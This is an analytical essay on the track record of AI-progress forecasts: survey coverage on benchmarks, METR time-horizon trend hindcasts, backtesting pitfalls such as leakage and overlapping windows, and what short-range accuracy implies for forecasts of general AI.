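The superforecasters' three probabilities add up to 0.366, and the experts' add up to 0.899. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, sums this low would occur 0.8% and 12% of the time, respectively. But the outcomes were far from independent, since the same few language models tend to set the records on all three benchmarks. If the three always rose and fell together, they would count as a single outcome. An average as low as the superforecasters' 12% would then occur 12% of the time, and one as low as the experts' 30% would occur 30% of the time.

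This calculation should exclude the Olympiad question because of censoring. Forecasters were predicting the year in which AI would win gold, so by mid-2025 the question could resolve only if the medal came early. If AI systems had failed that summer, the question would have remained open and the averages in the table would have looked better.

One participant warned against underestimating progress, citing Steinhardt's first-year results. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they had missed the news that Minerva had scored 50%. They later raised it. In August 2023, Steinhardt noted that Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. If the table gives the probability of a score at least as high as the actual result, neither result quite reached that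 percentile, since the superforecasters had given such scores a 9.3% chance on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, both above 5%.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly.

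This comparison is therefore a poor guide to benchmark forecasts. Predicting no change works well for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, but badly for a test on which AI scores rise by tens of points a year. The experts' advantage on AI questions also didn't extend to the full set of questions, where the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

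### The 2025 survey

The survey of 421 people introduced in the first section gives a closer look at ranges. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the questions, which asked for values at the end of 2025. Respondents gave a median for each number and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI later reported how many of the intervals contained each result:

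| Question | Value shown at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87%) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (86%) |
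| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (77%) |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 64 of 111 (58%) |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73%) |

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, because 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. The three companies in the revenue question were OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

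Coverage averages 81% over the five benchmarks and 77% over all seven questions. Both figures are close to 80%, so on average these respondents made their ranges about wide enough. Coverage was much worse in the small Metaculus sample from 2021, where only two of 16 outcomes fell inside the central 50% range.

Their medians were also far more accurate than a forecast of no change. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the medians missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast that scores would stay at their starting values missed by 40. Even if two of the starting values are replaced with the scores that OpenAI announced for its o3 model during the survey, the no-change forecast misses by 30 points. A line through past scores would be harder to beat, and the next section covers how accurate such lines are.

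### What seven outcomes can support

The respondents gave 906 intervals, but only seven results tested them. When revenue grew almost fivefold, it put 47 intervals wrong at once.

If the 906 intervals were independent, the standard error of their overall coverage would be about 1.4 percentage points. Treating each question's coverage as one observation gives a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% range from 67% to 87%. That range is too wide to show whether respondents like these are somewhat overconfident or somewhat too cautious. Dropping the revenue question alone raises average coverage from 77% to 80%.

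Even this calculation treats the seven questions as independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five depend on the same general capability. If so, the range should be wider.

An average near 80% can also come from some ranges that are too wide and others that are too narrow. Counting hits for each respondent would help show this, although even a person who answered all seven questions would have only seven ranges to count.

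The direction of the errors is also hard to judge. Epoch AI counts the 204 misses but doesn't separate results above the interval from results below it. The medians give a rough idea. Four of the five benchmark results were higher than the median forecast, but if each result were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least four would fall above it 19% of the time. Two of the four were only slightly higher, by 0.03 on RE-Bench and 0.7 percentage points on FrontierMath. Only the Cybench and OSWorld results support the view that respondents greatly underestimated progress, and on SWE-bench Verified they overestimated it.

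### Why the FrontierMath median was so accurate

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, and later respondents raised their forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, because o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median, as Binksmith and colleagues noted. The median forecast was therefore about 10% before the announcement and about 50% after it.

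The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined two groups with opposite errors. The leaderboard contains 138 people who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If that ratio had been different, the median could easily have been 10 points off. The coverage figures also combine the two groups. Separate figures would show whether people who forecast before o3 made their ranges wide enough for a surprise of that size.

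Some of the other errors began with the starting values that respondents saw. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench. Its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had expected the same gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and it would have missed by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

The revenue figure was out of date too, because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. At the end of 2024, the three companies' annualised revenue was closer to $6.4 billion than to $4.7 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. That is still well below the $30.4 billion result, so respondents also underestimated the growth.

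Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified turned out too high. Some respondents reasoned from a score of about 72%, which may have pushed the forecasts up. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but the model had five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one.

Forecasters also had to predict what companies would publish. Several respondents expected low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities. On RE-Bench, the result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. In cases like this, the best published score is a lower limit on what AI systems can do, so a forecaster who is right about capabilities can still miss the result.

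### Who answered, and who gave a range

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly, so their good forecasts of benchmark results don't show how well economists or government officials would do.

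Within the survey, people's long-term expectations made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts and scored slightly worse than the others, but the difference in scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Only 35% to 39% of respondents to each question gave a valid 80% interval, so the intervals come from an even more select group. People who add a range may think harder about uncertainty than people who skip it, in which case the 77% coverage would overstate how well the panel as a whole judges uncertainty. But the others may have skipped the ranges just to save time.

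Some respondents seem not to have considered the highest possible score. The estimated ceilings of the seven RE-Bench tasks average 1.82, but a few people forecast scores above that. Probability assigned to scores above a ceiling is wasted, although it doesn't reduce coverage, because an interval that contains the result still contains it after being widened to include impossible scores.

### Results that changed after the forecast

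Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that used AI Digest's verdict, resolved to the 70% to 80% range, which fits the corrected figure. But the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis still lists 66.3%, and Epoch AI doesn't mention recalculating the coverage. The 86% coverage in the table may therefore be based on the old result.

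This could matter because any interval that ended between the two figures would change from a hit to a miss. Survey respondents were told that students had completed 72.4% of the OSWorld tasks, and some may have used a number just below that as their upper limit. Intervals that began between the two figures would change from a miss to a hit, but there are probably fewer of them because the median forecast was 60%. If the correction reduced the number of hits by 20, coverage on OSWorld would fall to 70%, and the average over the five benchmarks would fall from 81% to 78%.

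The test also changed between the forecasts and the result. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

Ten Metaculus forecasters answered the same question in *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 70.8%, and their central 50% range, 62.3% to 80.1%, contained both the original and corrected results. The Metaculus question stayed open throughout 2025, so without the date of that forecast, we can't tell whether it looks better than the survey's median of 60% because the ten forecasters knew more about AI or because they forecast later.

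The organisers also had to judge how to resolve one of the yes-or-no questions. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk unresolved, because OpenAI had changed the framework that defined the risk levels. The final results count it as a "yes", so the first section's finding that all three risk levels went up depends partly on that decision. Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, also works for the AI Futures Project, whose staff took part in the survey. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of his role.

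### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, LEAP, that could produce a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Since June 2025, LEAP has asked 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations for forecasts in monthly surveys. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers chose which experts to invite, which avoids some of the self-selection in AI Digest's survey, although experts could still decline.

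For many quantities, LEAP's panelists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. If the forecasts are reliable, about half of the results should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the ranges contained only 35% of results, it would take about 85 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

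Murphy and colleagues also pool the experts' distributions. Across all the questions that allow this, 49% of the variation in the pooled distribution comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between them. If variation means variance, the pooled distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Anyone who calculates LEAP's coverage will therefore have to specify whether they are using individual experts' ranges or pooled ones.

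One of LEAP's first near-term forecasts already looks too low. The median expert had forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, but soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

The result is less surprising than it seems, however, because the score comes from only 15 problems. One reader of the Institute's results pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score on any set, so one lucky run can determine the year's result. A forecaster should have allowed for this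 by raising the median and raising the upper end of the range even more.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon may also prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

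On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast, and a further gain of about 10% would reach the experts' median of 3.4 hours. Growing from the earlier record of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. If horizons doubled at that rate from the Mythos result, they would exceed six hours by the end of the year. The experts' median would then be far too low, even though the growth rate it implied was reasonable, because it started from a record that was soon broken.

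Neither case gives a coverage figure for LEAP, because the published summaries include the medians for these two questions but not the quartiles. The two cases also drew attention because something surprising had happened, while questions on which progress is slow mostly remain open.

### Other forecasts for 2026

Forecasters who did well one year have still been surprised the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, registered new forecasts in early 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

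*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks how ten registered predictions about the year's AI capabilities stood on 13 August. One, made with 80% confidence, was that no AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. It already looked wrong, because an Anthropic model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June. Predictions that AI will not do something can't be confirmed until the year ends, so August was too early to count successes.

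AI Digest's 2026 survey will allow a more systematic comparison with 2025. The survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, asked about benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. It could double the number of outcomes to check forecasts against, but only once the year's results are in.

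## Can AI trend forecasts be tested on earlier data?

Researchers can test an AI trend forecast on earlier data if the forecast comes from a fixed rule. A rule such as "extend the line through past results" gives the same answer today from 2023 data as it would have given in 2023, so researchers can build a record without waiting for new outcomes. Published tests of this kind mostly cover lead times of a year or less, and they measure average error, which doesn't show whether stated probabilities are reliable.

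### How weather centres lengthen a record

Weather centres often upgrade their forecasting models, so the current version may have made real forecasts for only a few months. To learn how well it performs, meteorologists run it for past dates, starting each run from the weather observed on that date. The results are hindcasts, like the seasonal ones described earlier, and are also called reforecasts. A centre's real forecasts from the past 20 years would be less useful because they came from many versions of the model, most of them worse than the current one.

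Hindcasts can still make a model look more accurate than it is, because its developers know the past weather and may have adjusted the model until it reproduced that weather well. The risk is greater for AI trends, because a developer can remember every important result.

### The procedure for an AI trend

The date on which a forecaster makes a forecast, or pretends to, is the forecast's origin. A rolling-origin test moves this date forward through the record:

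1. Choose an origin, and collect only the data that someone could have had on that date.
2. Fit the trend to those data with a method chosen in advance.
3. Issue a full probability distribution for a later date, and store it unchanged.
4. Score it against the outcome, for example with the CRPS, and record its PIT value.
5. Move the origin forward and repeat.

Reconstructing what was known at an earlier date is difficult because organisations revise their data. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) therefore rebuilds the data available at each forecast date and scores each forecast against a version of the outcome chosen in advance. A hindcast of METR's time horizons that starts in autumn 2025 should use the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR reported for GPT-5 at the time, not the three and a half hours it reported after changing its tasks.

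In the third step, many trend models give only a line. If the line runs through the logarithms of past time horizons, the textbook variance for a new model's result is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)²],

where s is the typical scatter of past models around the line, n is the number of models, t<sub>i</sub> are their release dates, t̄ is the average of those dates, and t is the date of the forecast. The 1 in the brackets allows for the new model's own scatter. The other two terms allow for uncertainty in the line, which grows with distance from the past data. The formula assumes that models scatter independently and that the trend won't change. A forecaster can instead use the errors that the same method made at earlier origins with the same lead time. Those errors include the effects of past changes in trend, but it takes many origins to get a useful number of them.

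### Why overlapping windows are not independent tests

A rolling-origin test can produce many forecasts from a short period. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) covers 359 days and uses 48 starting dates (origins), seven days apart. At each origin, every method forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per method. But neighbouring 30-day windows share 23 days, and only 11 windows could fit in the period without overlapping. The houses also share a city's weather, so one heatwave can cause errors in the forecasts for all 38.

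AI trend models have little data. Suppose a model's data run from the start of 2019 to the start of 2026, and its first fit needs two years of data. It could make a one-year forecast every month from January 2021 to January 2025, but these 49 forecasts would cover only five separate years. If progress sped up suddenly in spring 2024, about a dozen forecasts would span the change, and they would probably all miss in the same direction. Neighbouring forecasts are also fitted to nearly all the same data, so a mistaken growth rate carries over from one to the next.

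### METR's trend as a test case

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' 50% time horizons against their release dates. It found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 60 minutes, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. The trend predicts a horizon for the later model of

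60 × 2<sup>346/207</sup> ≈ 190 minutes.

METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as long as predicted. Uncertainty about the doubling time doesn't explain the error, since the ends of its interval give predictions of only 2 hours 43 minutes and 4 hours 14 minutes.

This shows that the line rose too slowly, but it doesn't test a probability forecast. The interval from 166 to 240 days describes past growth and leaves out the scatter of individual models and any later change in trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to such changes and to doubts about whether the results apply to real-world work. To include the result, an 80% interval centred on 190 minutes on a logarithmic scale would have had to run from 51 minutes to 12 hours, with a lower end that allowed for no progress in a year.

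The comparison is rough for several reasons:

- The 207-day figure comes from a revised version of the paper that includes OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025. Strictly, a forecaster in February could not have used it. But the round figure of seven months that METR gave in March leads to almost the same prediction, 185 minutes.
- Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, while METR has used 228 since January 2026. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If they raised Opus 4.6's by as much, the old tasks would have given it about 7.7 hours, still 2.4 times the prediction.
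- METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, so without it the miss would probably have been larger.
- Measurements this long are imprecise, as METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates.
- The starting model matters. From o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the same doubling time predicts about five hours for Opus 4.6.

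None of these problems seems large enough to explain the whole gap, but they make "nearly four times" only a rough measure of the error.

Testing the trend from a second starting point wouldn't add much evidence. Starting from GPT-5's three and a half hours in August 2025, the 207-day trend predicts about six and a half hours for Opus 4.6, which is again too low. Both hindcasts are checked against the same Opus 4.6 result, so if the model was unusually strong, or its measurement was lucky, both predictions would be too low for the same reason.

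### How a later growth rate leaks the answer

In January 2026 METR published a much shorter doubling time of 89 days, fitted to models released since 2024. The table shows what different doubling times predict for Opus 4.6, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes:

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Leading models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
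| 143 days | Models from 2024 | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 14.8 hours |
| 70 days | Scores on SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | 31 hours |

The 89-day figure comes closest to the actual 12 hours, but using it here is leakage, meaning that information from after the origin has entered the forecast. METR's fit included models released during most of the 346 days the forecast is meant to cover, so the forecast would largely repeat growth that had already been measured. The 89-day trend should have a separate test, with an origin in January 2026 and only later models as outcomes.

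Kwa and colleagues report the other three doubling times in the same paper. These doubling times give predictions from 3 to 31 hours, so someone who already knew the result could make a trend forecast look accurate by weighting them to match it. A fair test requires choosing one doubling time, or a weight for each, before seeing the result.

### Changes in trend

By spring 2025 there were signs that progress had sped up. According to Kwa and colleagues, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period since 2019, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But they had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven leading models. A sensible forecaster might have given some probability to each growth rate. Yet even the trend through the 2024 models predicted less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

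They also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without their shortest tasks, matched the longer trend since 2019. This supports the idea that growth had been fairly steady. But the check uses later data to reconstruct earlier results, so it can't show how well a forecaster in 2023 would have done.

The way METR measures difficulty may also have affected the trend. In the reanalysis described in the first section, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Models could therefore pass through that range with fairly small improvements, which might have made growth look too fast while leading models were in it. This doesn't explain the miss for Opus 4.6, because the growth from one hour to 12 took place above that range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are harder.

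An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more as the lead time increases. Kwa and colleagues give an example based on o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If METR's tasks made every horizon look twice as long as it was, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

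Kwa and colleagues list reasons the growth rate could change again. Training models to carry out long series of actions may have caused the recent speed-up, but the easiest gains from this training may run out. Limits on computing power could slow growth, and AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. Past data can show how much the growth rate has varied, but they contain too few changes to show how often to expect another.

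### What published backtests measured

Researchers outside meteorology usually call a test on past data a backtest. An early example by David Owen (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used to train each model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict the combined score but not performance on individual tasks. That is plausible because forecast errors on different tasks partly cancel in a combined score. A good backtest on an average score is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict any single ability.

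Pimpale and colleagues ran a fuller backtest with 38 language models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the final comparison, they counted only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored.

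They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, from either a model's release date or its training computation. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score. One such measure was a summary of scores across benchmarks, and the other was a rating from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The typical errors (root mean square) were:

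| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through the summary of benchmarks | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |

These numbers measure only average accuracy. With an average error of 9.5 points, a forecaster's 80% intervals could contain 80% of the results or only half, depending on their width. To test reliability, Pimpale and colleagues would have had to forecast a probability distribution for each later score and check the PIT values. Even with those forecasts, they would have had only three test periods, some as short as two months, and they acknowledge that this gives little evidence about longer forecasts.

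They then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks, on which models act over many steps, for January 2026. The 2025 survey in the previous section asked about the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

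On the first two, the trend did slightly better than the survey median. On RE-Bench it did much worse, but that forecast assumed little effort to get the best performance out of each model. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low and that their method ignored gains from letting models reason for longer before answering.

The date forecasts came with 95% intervals. The interval for a RE-Bench score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central estimate around December 2026. The best published score had passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate. An interval of almost eight years is hard to miss, so this result is weak evidence of whether the method's intervals are reliable.

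Most backtests from 2026 cover easier or different problems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores from those of older models and a few of its own. For DeepSeek-R1, using data from 23 older models, the median error was 12 points when the method was given one of the model's scores and 3.7 points when it was given ten. The method could help fill gaps in a forecast record. But the new model has to exist already, so the backtest doesn't show how well anyone can predict future progress.

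In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) forecast how accurately 19 unchanged models would handle new questions from the next month or year in up to 12 datasets. For yearly forecasts, repeating the latest score gave an average error about a third lower than averaging all past scores. Using older scores increased the errors, especially the largest ones. This is a reason to give recent data more weight, but a rule that works when questions change may not work when models improve. The study measured the size of the errors, not the reliability of stated probabilities.

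*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) runs a test closer to the METR example. It fits METR's trend to leading models released before a break date linked to coding agents, then compares the predictions with later models. Its trend lines exclude models with horizons above 16 hours, because METR considers those measurements unreliable. Excluding such models from the outcomes as well would favour slow trends, because the models that exceed a forecast by the widest margin are the most likely to pass 16 hours. A better test would record these outcomes as "above 16 hours" and score the probability that the forecast gave to that range.

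Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis uses the Brier score and other proper scores. But it holds back groups of tasks rather than later AI systems, and it doesn't use release dates to fit the curve. It therefore tests how well a curve predicts success on unfamiliar tasks, not how well it predicts the performance of the next year's models.

### Choosing the method or the benchmarks afterwards

Comparing many methods on the same past data makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose six methods are equally good, but luck makes their measured errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the six will appear about 2.5 points more accurate than it is. A tester can avoid this by choosing the method using earlier forecast dates and reporting its error only on later ones.

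Financial researchers sometimes go further and register the whole test in advance. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) froze its code before opening the final data, and an audit by a separate AI agent found no sign that forecasts used later information. The paper also discloses that scripts had printed the average and spread of returns in the final data before the freeze, although nobody had seen individual returns or forecasts for that data. People who forecast AI progress can't keep past benchmark results even this well hidden from themselves, because anyone who designs a trend model today knows roughly how fast AI has improved. The best they can do is use simple, common methods and publish the results of every version they tried.

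The choice of benchmarks can also bias a test. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to show further progress. If a tester in 2026 uses only benchmarks that have stayed informative since 2023, the test excludes any on which scores jumped from 10% to 95% in a single year, which are the cases that a cautious trend would have missed by the most. The tester should instead list the benchmarks in use at each origin and follow all of them, including those later abandoned.

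New benchmarks have a different bias. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often select tasks on which current models do badly. Some of those tasks may be hard only for the models used in the selection, so the next models can quickly score higher without being much more capable in general.

### Forecasters that already know the results

A language model tested on past questions may have learned the outcomes during training. If someone asks a model trained in 2026 to imagine that it is February 2025 and forecast the next year's time horizons, it may recall Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) call this foreknowledge bias in *AIA Forecaster*. Search tools can also leak answers, for example when someone has updated a web page that still carries an old date. Alur and colleagues built a system to detect such leaks and found that enforcing a cutoff date is surprisingly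 difficult.

One precaution is to test only models published before the outcomes occurred. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) starts all its forecasts on 1 January 2026 and uses only forecasting models published before then. A model's publication date is easier to check than the last date in its training data, because some developers only summarize that data. But since all the forecasts start on the same date, the test can't show whether the models would perform as well in another year.

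Researchers can also try to measure the leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares language models' results on past questions with archived forecasts made in real time. One of its experiments uses two versions of a language model, trained identically except that one's training data also included documents from the benchmark. Any difference in their benchmark scores should come from those documents.

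Leakage can make a forecast score worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compares forecasts from models trained only on data available at the time with those from versions trained on later data. For each later year tested, the later versions did worse in at least 17 of 20 comparisons. One small model, forecasting six months ahead, beat a simple historical average by 17.4%, while the following year's version beat it by 4.9%. Testers therefore can't correct for leakage by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

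The only complete protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Alur and colleagues did this with questions from active prediction markets, and their system came close to the markets' accuracy in a modest sample. Many market questions resolve within days or weeks, but a live test of one-year forecasts of AI progress takes at least a year to produce its first result.

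## What do short-range records say about long-range AI forecasts?

A good record on one-year forecasts is only weak evidence that the same person's ten-year forecasts are reliable, because some errors hardly matter over a year but grow very large over a decade. Almost no long-range AI forecasts have resolved yet, but evaluators can already check whether forecasters revise their probabilities sensibly and whether AI is advancing as fast as a published scenario described.

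### Why reliability depends on lead time

Suppose a forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizons. New models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the forecaster's 80% intervals allow for that scatter. But the forecaster treats the growth rate as known, when it is really uncertain by half a doubling per year (again one standard deviation). The scatter is the same at every lead time, while the growth-rate error builds up year after year:

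| Lead time | Actual standard deviation of the error | Results inside the "80%" intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 doublings | 75% |
| 5 years | 2.7 doublings | 37% |
| 10 years | 5.1 doublings | 20% |

One-year forecast intervals are nearly right, so an evaluator would need about 530 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that they are miscalibrated. Ten-year intervals from the same person using the same method miss the outcome four times out of five.

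Evaluators need a separate reliability diagram or rank histogram for each lead time, because forecast performance can change with lead time. The Metaculus community's forecasts may show this, since their advantage over a constant 50% forecast seemed to disappear at six months, although on few questions.

### General AI will supply one outcome

In its survey of April and May 2026, the LEAP panel gave forecasts for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists.

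The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but they imply that the experts' probability of AGI passed 50% at some date between 2050 and 2065.

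When the question resolves, it will add one outcome to the record, however many experts or simulations produced the forecasts. If AGI arrived in 2035, the experts would have given less than a 20% chance to a date that early, but even reliable forecasters see outcomes that surprising in nearly one case out of five. Asking about several definitions of general AI would add questions, but the same advances would probably settle most of them.

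### Arguments for carrying short-range results over

Better training methods and spending on chips affect both next year's benchmark scores and the date of general AI, so someone who understands these causes should have an advantage in forecasting both. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to match humans at every task before 2030 also forecast faster progress on benchmarks. If their benchmark forecasts prove too high, they have some reason to move their dates for human-level AI later.

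People also seem to keep the same forecasting habits across questions. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) analysed forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. Those who revised their forecasts of one event by an unusually large amount tended to do the same for others. Someone who overreacts to news about elections may well overreact to news about AI.

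A few people have also made detailed forecasts several years ahead. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, described how AI might develop over the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who had just written a new scenario with him, judged the old one remarkably accurate. Alexander lists some errors, including two events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025.

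Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is better evidence about long-range skill than another year of benchmark forecasts would be. But the judge was a co-author of his, and people remember a scenario from 2021 mainly if it turned out well. His success shows that good forecasts five years ahead are possible, but it doesn't show how often forecasters like him produce them.

### Arguments against

Short-range questions about benchmarks may not test what matters for forecasts of general AI. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect general AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Eli Lifland, another co-author of the new scenario, and the start-up Mechanize differ crucially on this point. Two forecasters who disagree about what benchmarks measure could both predict every score correctly for years and still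 differ by decades on when general AI will arrive.

The growth rate can also change, as it may have in 2024, and a record from before a change provides little evidence about what happens afterward. The largest possible change is that AI systems speed up AI research, which would matter far more for a ten-year forecast than for most of the one-year forecasts that have resolved.

Long-range forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the first milestone would seem likely to lead to the second fairly soon. Even under a single definition, wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Benchmark scores have no comparable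 ambiguity, so success at forecasting them doesn't show that someone can forecast a milestone whose meaning is disputed.

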